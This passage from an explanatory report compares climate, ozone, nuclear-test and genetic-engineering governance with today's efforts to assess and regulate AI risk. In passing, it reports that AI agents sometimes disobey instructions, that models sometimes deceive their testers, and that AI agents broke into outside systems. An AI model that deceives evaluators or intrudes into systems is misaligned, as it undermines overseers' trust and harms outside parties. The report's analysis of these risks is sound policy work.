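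The organisations behind the Villach meetings set up a six-member advisory group, but governments did not trust it. One observer compared its members to private consultants, according to Skodvin's *Origin and Design*. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. American agencies disagreed about how serious climate change was and compromised by asking for an "intergovernmental mechanism". In 1988 two UN bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are states. Skodvin thinks the Americans also wanted more control. They chaired the working group on policy responses and reportedly used the position to argue that there was no urgency.

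The IPCC finished its first report in 1990. The UN General Assembly noted the findings and decided to open treaty negotiations, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023), and governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The IPCC credits its report with a "decisive role" in this. The IPCC is not a neutral source, but the order of events supports its claim. The scientists were certain that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but did not expect to detect the resulting warming unequivocally for at least another decade. Governments therefore started negotiating based on a measured rise in greenhouse gases and a trusted theory, before anyone had clearly observed the resulting warming.

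### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Every few years its authors review published work in three volumes, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. The procedure, as laid down by the IPCC (2013), has seven main steps:

1. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the IPCC's elected leadership) nominate people for a meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget.
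2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau makes the selection and can add experts whom nobody nominated.
3. The authors draft the chapters and must describe competing views that have significant scientific support.
4. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
5. Governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight weeks.
6. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line.
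7. Governments "accept" the full chapters without going through them line by line.

Governments can soften sentences in the summary of an IPCC report, and *Politics of approval*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes the approval session as their last chance to "contain, control or elevate" what the scientists have written. But the summary has to stay consistent with the report's chapters, and the lead authors advise on whether it does. No such rule applies to the text of an AI summit declaration.

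### The scale of likelihood and confidence

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so IPCC authors attach numbers to them. The table shows the scale from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The last column places some of the AI estimates described earlier beside the narrowest term that fits them, although the questions behind those estimates differ slightly.

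| Term | Probability | Estimate of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | – |
| Very likely | 90–100% | – |
| Likely | 66–100% | – |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Audience at a Harvard event, median |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | AI researchers in 2023, mean (16.2%) |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI researchers in 2023, median (5%) |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in 2022 (0.38%) |

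Confidence is a separate scale with five levels, from "very low" to "very high". A chapter's author team chooses a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree (low, medium or high). The team can therefore have high confidence in a finding without being able to put a probability on it.

The IPCC's likelihood scale would work badly for the most extreme AI risks. A 5% chance of human extinction would be "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring. Mastrandrea and colleagues would probably advise against any likelihood term here, because they want authors to avoid such terms when the underlying processes are poorly understood. Anyone assessing these risks would then have to write something like "limited evidence, low agreement". This would be honest, but a minister could not use it to compare the costs and benefits of a testing law.

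Narrower findings would warrant more confidence. Bengio's team has already said that AI "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing, and there is probably enough evidence to say with high confidence that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions.

The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy is for each member to write down an estimate before the discussion. The scientists who negotiate joint statements on AI could do this and publish the range of estimates alongside the agreed sentence.

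### What line-by-line approval gains and costs

The most famous sentence in the IPCC's second report shows how governments change the wording of scientific findings. At a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, scientists proposed describing the human influence on the climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted weaker language, and delegates spent hours looking for another adjective. They eventually approved the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

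Changing "appreciable" to "discernible" weakened the sentence somewhat, because an influence can be large enough to detect without being large enough to matter. In exchange, countries that depended on oil exports accepted that people were changing the climate. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol two years later, none could easily dismiss that finding as the opinion of foreign scientists. According to Skodvin, Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 convention, gave the IPCC's design much of the credit for "educating many government bureaucrats".

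After the meeting, the authors revised one of the chapters, partly to take account of governments' comments, and the physicist Frederick Seitz publicly accused them of corrupting the review process. IPCC rules allow later changes to a chapter to keep it consistent with the summary, but outsiders understandably found this suspicious.

Governments have since become much slower to approve reports, and they now argue about when reports should appear as well as what they should contain. The current round of work began in July 2023. By November 2025, governments had failed at four meetings in a row to agree on publication dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). Most wanted all three volumes in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate. Objectors including China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa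 argued that a tight schedule would put too much pressure on developing countries. Lisa Schipper, who wrote for the previous report, called the refusal to set a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Some small-island states with very few officials wanted the faster schedule, which makes the objection about pressure on developing countries less convincing.

At the same meeting, delegates agreed on the outline of a report on carbon removal only after dropping its chapter on removing CO2 directly from water. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, complained that they were "deliberating on pronouns and footnotes" while a hurricane crossed the Caribbean.

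In Ethiopia in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report, AR7 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Under the options then being considered, the last of its three volumes would come out between September 2028 and July 2029 (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). In early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

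### What the 97% is a percentage of

Governments' approval of a summary is negotiated consensus. To measure how widely scientists agree, researchers have mostly counted published papers.

The historian Naomi Oreskes made the first well-known count in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), analysing the abstracts of 928 papers on "global climate change" published between 1993 and 2003. Researchers explicitly or implicitly accepted that people were warming the planet in three-quarters of the abstracts, took no position in the rest, and rejected the idea in none.

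John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise with 11,944 abstracts in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). About 66.4% of the abstracts contained no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed a human cause, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. Of the abstracts that addressed the question, 97% endorsed a human cause. The popular version, "97% of scientists agree", misstates this result, which is a percentage of papers rather than scientists.

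Critics objected to leaving out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. Cook's team replied that abstracts are short and that scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. The team had also asked the papers' authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 did. By those ratings, about 36% of the papers took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause for global warming. Only 14% of the authors contacted replied, which is close to the response rate of the AI Impacts survey.

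David Legates and colleagues made the stronger objection that the study defined endorsement too loosely. They found only 41 abstracts that explicitly blamed people for most of the warming since 1950. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the 97%, but few abstracts on any subject are that precise, and hardly any in the sample claimed the opposite. The economist Richard Tol, who attacked the study's methods, put the figure at about 91% and still accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

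Later studies found similar or higher agreement. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) reviewed a random sample of 3,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,780 earth scientists and found that 91% agreed that human activity was the main cause of warming, rising to 100% among those who had published most on climate. By contrast, AI researchers who had barely thought about extinction risk from AI gave the same median estimate of it as everyone else.

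These studies measured agreement on the cause of warming, not its severity. A scientist who expects 1.5°C of warming from doubled CO2 and one who expects 4.5°C both belong to the 97%. The closest equivalent in AI would be a claim about behaviour that researchers have already observed, such as that models sometimes deceive their testers. Agreement on that might also be very high, but it would not show agreement about extinction.

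### Why AI researchers find it harder to agree

Charney's group could start from measurements showing that CO2 in the air had risen from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. There is no similar measurement for extreme AI risk. Researchers can measure how long a task an AI agent completes or how often it breaks a rule, but nobody knows how to convert those numbers into a probability of catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would be new, so there is no past frequency to rely on either. Climate scientists also had to forecast conditions that nobody had experienced, but they could check parts of the forecast every year.

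Charney and colleagues could make that forecast because they shared a theory. They calculated that doubling CO2 would add about four watts of heat per square metre, and were fairly confident that this was right to within 25%. Laboratory measurements and satellite data supported the method. Most of the disagreement was about how the climate would then respond, for example how clouds would change. Even so, their range for the warming was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, a threefold difference, while the estimates of AI catastrophe in the table above differ more than a hundredfold.

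AI researchers have no equation that predicts which goals a model will acquire from its training, or whether it will keep to them in a new situation. They rely on experiments and informal arguments. The two groups in Field's survey also began with different views of what AI is. A forecast of extinction also depends on what companies and governments will do, which is the kind of question Charney's group declined to answer.

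Private companies also control much more of the evidence on AI risk than on climate change. Anyone with the right equipment can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but a scientist needs the developer's permission to study a frontier model before its release. The developer may also have the best data on what went wrong. Oil companies did have some private knowledge. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that Exxon's own scientists had predicted warming accurately since the late 1970s while the company cast doubt on it in public. The heads of several AI companies have instead endorsed warnings about their own products. This makes it less likely that secrecy about the danger explains the disagreement over AI risk, but outsiders still need access to the companies' data.

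The physics of the atmosphere also stays the same throughout an assessment. After forty years of work, the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 of the warming from doubled CO2 was still Charney's 3°C, with a narrower likely range of 2.5–4°C. AI researchers study systems that companies replace every few months. Even the IPCC's special report on a single topic, cities, is due two years after its authors first met in March 2025 (IPCC Working Group II, *Experts needed for 2 IPCC workshops*, 2025). In half that time, the best AI agents went from failing most of the tasks in a test of reproducing software flaws to passing most of them.

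Government ownership is the one difference that governments could remove by themselves, since they do not approve the text of either AI assessment.

### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

In late October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) suggested a new body inspired by the IPCC in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Mustafa Suleyman then ran Inflection AI, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. A companion article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, lists questions for the panel, including which models exist, what they can do, who is using them and how they might develop over the next three years. The panel would also give early warning of new dangers.

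The case for an IPCC-style panel on AI is that governments cannot regulate sensibly while they disagree about basic facts. The argument is good, though the proposal came partly from people whose companies the panel would have to examine. The panel's task would also be quite different from the IPCC's. IPCC authors can find most of what they need in published papers, whereas a complete account of what AI systems can do would require access to unreleased models.

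In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Trager (2024) raised the related problem that such a commission would have limited scientific research on advanced AI to assess. Research has grown since then, and two large assessments have found enough to fill a report, though large gaps remain on biological weapons.

Other critics opposed an IPCC for AI on political grounds. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* called the IPCC's own reports "supposedly authoritative". A Fox News opinion article argued that extreme scenarios had distorted climate projections and would distort AI projections too, and that Schmidt was naive to assume good faith among rival states.

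The complaint about scenarios has some basis. In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* to colleagues presenting a very high emissions path as "business as usual". But line-by-line approval is unlikely to cause alarmism, since Saudi Arabia has to accept every line, and governments weakened the Madrid sentence.

Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle, but governments still founded the IPCC during the Cold War, and a Soviet scientist, Yuri Izrael, chaired one of its three working groups. A shared assessment requires less trust than a treaty because no state has to disarm. But the present deadlock over dates shows that a minority of governments can delay a shared assessment for years without disputing any of its findings.

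In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment proposed two kinds of report to get around the trade-off. The UN would produce broad reports every few years with deep involvement from member states, as the IPCC does, and a separate body would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned against a purely scientific process under the UN, which might dilute the material on risk without gaining much legitimacy.

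The arrangement governments set up in 2025 is close to that third option, although appointment by the General Assembly gives the UN panel more standing than Carnegie feared. The panel covers loss of control only briefly. The early IPCC's mandate went further than either AI body's in one respect, because the General Assembly asked it in 1988 for recommendations, including elements of a possible climate convention, while both AI bodies have chosen not to recommend policies.

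It would probably be a mistake now for governments to approve a full AI assessment line by line. The United States and China could each block any sentence, and the text might be out of date before they finished. It could work for governments to approve only a page or two of findings that are unlikely to change soon, such as that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Experts would control the rest and update it every few months. Ministers would then have accepted at least a few facts that they could not later disown.

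### Agreement without lower emissions

Atmospheric CO2 rose by about one part per million a year between 1958 and the Charney report in 1979. It reached 423.9 parts per million in 2024, after the largest annual increase on record, according to a draft meeting report by the IPCC (2026). The average rise since 1979 was about two parts per million a year. The planet warmed by a further 0.5°C in the IPCC's first 30 years, according to Physics World.

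Countries went on burning more fossil fuel even after scientists had identified the cause of global warming, measured it and persuaded almost every government to accept their findings. Emissions might have been higher still without the IPCC, but there is no way to test this. The findings did not settle who should pay for moving away from fossil fuels. A country that gives up cheap coal bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that do nothing.

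Governments deciding whether to slow down AI would face a similar problem, even if every researcher gave them the same probability of catastrophe. Better science could make a deal easier to justify, but governments would still have to negotiate it. They reached a deal on the ozone layer much faster than on climate, though the science was younger and substitutes were easier to find.

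## How scientists' warnings worked on ozone, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering

Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Biologists asked for a pause in some genetic experiments, also in 1974, and the US issued official rules within two years. Scientists warned about nuclear war in 1955, but the first treaty came eight years later and restricted only weapons testing. The nuclear danger was the most certain of the three, so certainty does not explain which warnings led to strong rules. How much people had to give up to comply explains more.

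### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that because CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. Two other researchers had already worked out that chlorine there would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

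DuPont, the leading manufacturer, replied a year later with a full-page newspaper advertisement stating that "nothing is settled", according to The Revelator. The objection was reasonable, since nobody had yet observed the damage. But in 1977 the US Congress let regulators act against any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere, so they did not have to wait for proof.

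Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, promising to cooperate on research but not limiting any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the treaty that followed, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions.

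Governments adopted that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The science was still far from settled. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emission rates. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic "ozone hole" as an anomaly that might have a natural cause. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel found that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere since 1969 and established that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic loss.

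The dates support Benedick's account, although it is flattering to the negotiators. The ozone hole was discovered two years before the treaty, but GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* puts the discovery two months after it, which makes the negotiators look even bolder.

It is harder to tell how much public alarm about the hole contributed. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a world "struck with fear" that then acted. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that newspapers in the US, Britain, China and the Soviet Union published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when much of the policy took shape. They could both be right, because Pielke's period includes the Vienna Convention, which set no limits, but ends before the Montreal negotiations.

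### How governments tightened the ozone treaty

The negotiators expected to revise the treaty as they learned more, so they set up independent panels to review the science, technology and economics at regular intervals. New findings soon showed that halving CFCs would not be enough. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural concentration of 0.6 parts per billion to about two with no visible effect on ozone, but above that level ozone collapsed each spring. By the late 1980s the concentration was three parts per billion and rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent, so governments decided to phase out CFCs. They also extended the controls from eight chemicals to more than 90. Production of ozone-depleting substances has since fallen by 98%, according to GESDA.

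The usual explanation for this success is that substitutes were cheap and producers were few. There were indeed few producers, and in Europe, ICI, Atochem and Hoechst had so much influence that Benedick's team came across an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. In the United States, a coalition of about 500 producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, a year before the treaty.

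Substitutes for CFCs were not ready for many uses in 1987, and opponents of the treaty said that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. Benedick argues that the treaty created these alternatives by assuring companies that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T announced a circuit-board cleaning fluid that it had helped derive from citrus fruit. Even before substitutes were ready, the large chemical companies could reasonably expect to invent them and sell them to the same customers. A treaty that threatened their whole business would have met much stronger resistance.

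Poorer countries had a different objection. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Governments eventually created a fund to help poorer countries switch to the new technology, which made the limits easier for them to accept. The summit hosts in Paris and New Delhi, by contrast, promoted access to AI and left out limits on dangerous systems.

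### Nuclear weapons and the Pugwash conferences

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London warning that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril". Eleven people had signed it, including Albert Einstein and eight other Nobel laureates. They asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, who had a lodge there, paid for the meeting. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). The AI scientists' dialogues held since 2023 follow the same model.

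Western participants could criticise their governments, which often distrusted them for it. Communist governments chose their own participants, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Soviet scientists therefore had less freedom but better access to their leaders. Kraft and Sachse consider this imbalance decisive in making the conferences a useful back channel, because a Western scientist who persuaded a Soviet colleague might indirectly reach the Kremlin. Chinese scientists with close ties to the state may give the AI dialogues a similar advantage.

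The best documentary evidence of the scientists' influence is *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, a letter Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader in the autumn of 1962. The two governments broadly agreed on banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but disagreed about underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Scientists at a recent Pugwash conference had suggested unmanned seismic stations. Kennedy agreed with Khrushchev that the idea was interesting, but wanted more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, along with some on-site inspections.

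The negotiators then argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered up to three, and the United States came down from 10 to 20 to seven, according to *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984). They never agreed on a number, so the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

The scientists' idea had reached both leaders, as few ideas from scientific meetings do, but it concerned the part of the ban the leaders failed to agree on. Kennedy's letter shows that they were already close to agreement on the tests the treaty did prohibit.

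Governments had other reasons to sign. American documents collected by the National Security Archive point to world opinion, pressure from allies and fear that more countries would get the bomb. Wittner's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* credits the disarmament campaign. Radioactive fallout had given the public a direct reason to care, especially after the American "Bravo" test of 1954, which was as powerful as 15 million tons of TNT. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, von Hippel (2025) said that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

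### The treaty on missile defence

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to believe that such defences made war more likely. If each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the other side's, the remaining 200 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side dares to strike. But if one side builds a defence that can stop 190 missiles, only ten would get through, and that side might think it could survive striking first. The other side's obvious response is to build more missiles.

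These numbers are invented. The argument was new to many Soviet scientists, and the Americans pressed it on them at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. In a case study of the treaty that draws on work by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, Rani finds strong evidence that this changed minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year.

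There is very little evidence about what the Soviet scientists then told their leaders. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had already concluded that missile defence would not work and would have given it up without advice from Pugwash.

People involved in the negotiations later credited Pugwash with helping to bring about both treaties, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded a literature review. A 1972 Soviet memo, quoted in slides on the website of the physics institute ICTP, attributes six agreements to Pugwash proposals. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who wrote the memo, headed the Soviet Pugwash group, so he had a reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. Historians may never settle how much Pugwash contributed, because participants preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone.

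Rani picked this case because it looked like a success, so it cannot show how often unofficial talks work. It does suggest that they are worth trying, because they cost so little. The American Pugwash group wanted $50,000 for 1963, about $410,000 in 2019 prices, and usually had to manage on half of that. But the missile treaty came 15 years after the first conference. If a dialogue about AI took that long to change an official position, the change would come far too late.

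### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A colleague objected, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 new enzymes had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms, and researchers at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

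Berg and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974 and published their report that July. They asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and splicing DNA from animal viruses into other viruses or into bacterial DNA. They also asked researchers to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

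About 150 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They tried to match each kind of experiment with suitable precautions, such as secure laboratories and weakened bacteria. Nobody knew how large the danger was, and they had stopped the experiments that might have shown it. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a talk by lawyers on the third evening helped participants focus. The lawyers described the damages that scientists might have to pay after an accident and predicted that government would insist on a say.

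The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. The next morning participants argued over it until lunch, when Berg called for a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Stanley Cohen also voted against it, protesting that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that depended on NIH grants had good reason to comply. The NIH began to relax the rules in late 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. Countries in the ozone treaty instead tightened its rules, because new evidence showed that the problem was worse than they had thought. Both sets of rules lasted partly because someone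 was responsible for revising them.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

Apart from 16 journalists and four lawyers, the participants were all scientists, mostly American molecular biologists. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, notes that nobody represented ethics, social science, ecology, epidemiology or public-interest groups. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking scientists to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

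The public soon got involved anyway. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, recalls years of recriminations, court cases and draft laws. The scientists had agreed among themselves within days, but spent about five years regaining public trust.

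Historians and scientists still disagree about whether Asilomar is a good model. *Self-Regulation of Science*, a history of the NIH guidelines, credits scientists with four decades of successful self-regulation. A critique that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the fiftieth anniversary calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic" and objects to treating it as a precedent for new technologies. The absence of disasters cannot settle this, because there would also have been none if the danger had never existed. The critics have a stronger case about what the meeting left out. Molecular biologists were well placed to judge whether a bacterium might escape, but had no special authority to decide who should benefit from the technology or how much risk the neighbours should accept. AI companies that set their own thresholds face the same objection, and they have far more money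 at stake than the biologists did.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

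The scientists thought that nobody could build a mirror cell for at least ten years. They recommended that researchers not try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, which makes the warning more credible because they were proposing to give up their own research. By contrast, several heads of AI companies have signed warnings about extinction and kept building larger models.

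Giving up mirror bacteria is also much easier than giving up frontier AI. No company sells them, and chemists can still make individual mirror molecules for medicines without creating an organism that reproduces.

### Scoring AI against the earlier cases

The table rates five conditions that may help turn a warning into a rule. A score of 2 means the condition was favourable, 1 means it was mixed, and 0 means it was an obstacle. The scores are rough judgements.

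| Condition | CFCs, 1987 | Test ban, 1963 | Genetic engineering, 1976 | Mirror life, 2024 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | 1: good theory, no proof | 2: measurable fallout | 1: size of danger unknown | 1: strong among signatories | 1: agreement on precautions, not on probability |
| Few actors to bind | 2: a few large producers | 2: three governments | 2: laboratories reliant on public funders | 2: a few laboratories | 1: few developers, many users of open models |
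| Ability to verify | 2: traceable goods and air samples | 2: tests detectable from abroad | 1: grant conditions | 1: grant conditions | 0: no agreed method |
| Low cost of restraint | 1: replacements likely | 2: underground tests still legal | 2: short delay, safer laboratories | 2: no product to lose | 0: restricts the main product |
| Visible shock | 1: ozone hole, cause unproven | 2: Bravo and the Cuban missile crisis | 0: none | 0: none | 1: security incidents, no mass casualties |

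AI scores 1 for expert agreement because most researchers want more safety work, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold. Ozone also scores 1, and governments still acted on it, so disagreement among experts is probably not the main obstacle to government action on AI.

There are about as few frontier AI developers as there were large CFC producers. But a factory that used CFCs had to keep buying them, whereas anyone who has downloaded an AI model can keep running it after the developer stops. This difference lowers the score from 2 to 1.

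Verification deserves a 0 for now. A country could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but it cannot tell from outside a foreign laboratory whether its model has crossed a danger threshold. Large data centres are easy to find, so the score would rise if the United States and China agreed to let inspectors into theirs.

The biggest difference between AI and these earlier cases is how much companies and governments would have to give up. Companies would have to delay the products they are competing to sell, and governments would have to accept slower progress in a technology they consider vital to their security. Benedick's account of ozone suggests that a firm rule could reduce these losses by making it profitable to invent safer systems. But a safer AI system would have to match its rivals at almost everything, whereas a CFC substitute only had to do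 a single job, such as cooling a refrigerator.

AI scores 1 for a visible shock. Leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, but none of the incidents was on the scale of the Castle Bravo nuclear test. A larger shock may not be necessary, because biologists got their rules on genetic engineering without one. But those rules imposed little burden, and governments usually need a stronger push to accept more burdensome ones.

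### Objections to the analogies

All three older warnings led to rules, so comparing them cannot show how often warnings fail. Jehn (2026) calls the Montreal Protocol a stunning success but argues that its lessons do not transfer easily even to climate change, which also involves gases in the atmosphere. AI has even less in common with ozone depletion. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), by contrast, recommends the treaty's mix of incentives, penalties and regular reporting for cyber threats. The comparison is weakest on reporting, because a state can hide a cyberattack much more easily than a chemical factory.

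The earlier cases may be more useful as a guide to which AI rules to try first. A duty to report serious incidents would be a better first step than a limit on training, because it costs companies little and victims can often confirm whether an incident happened. Governments also started with the easier part on ozone and nuclear testing. They moved from research on ozone to a phase-out within a few years, but did not agree on a treaty banning all underground nuclear explosions until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.
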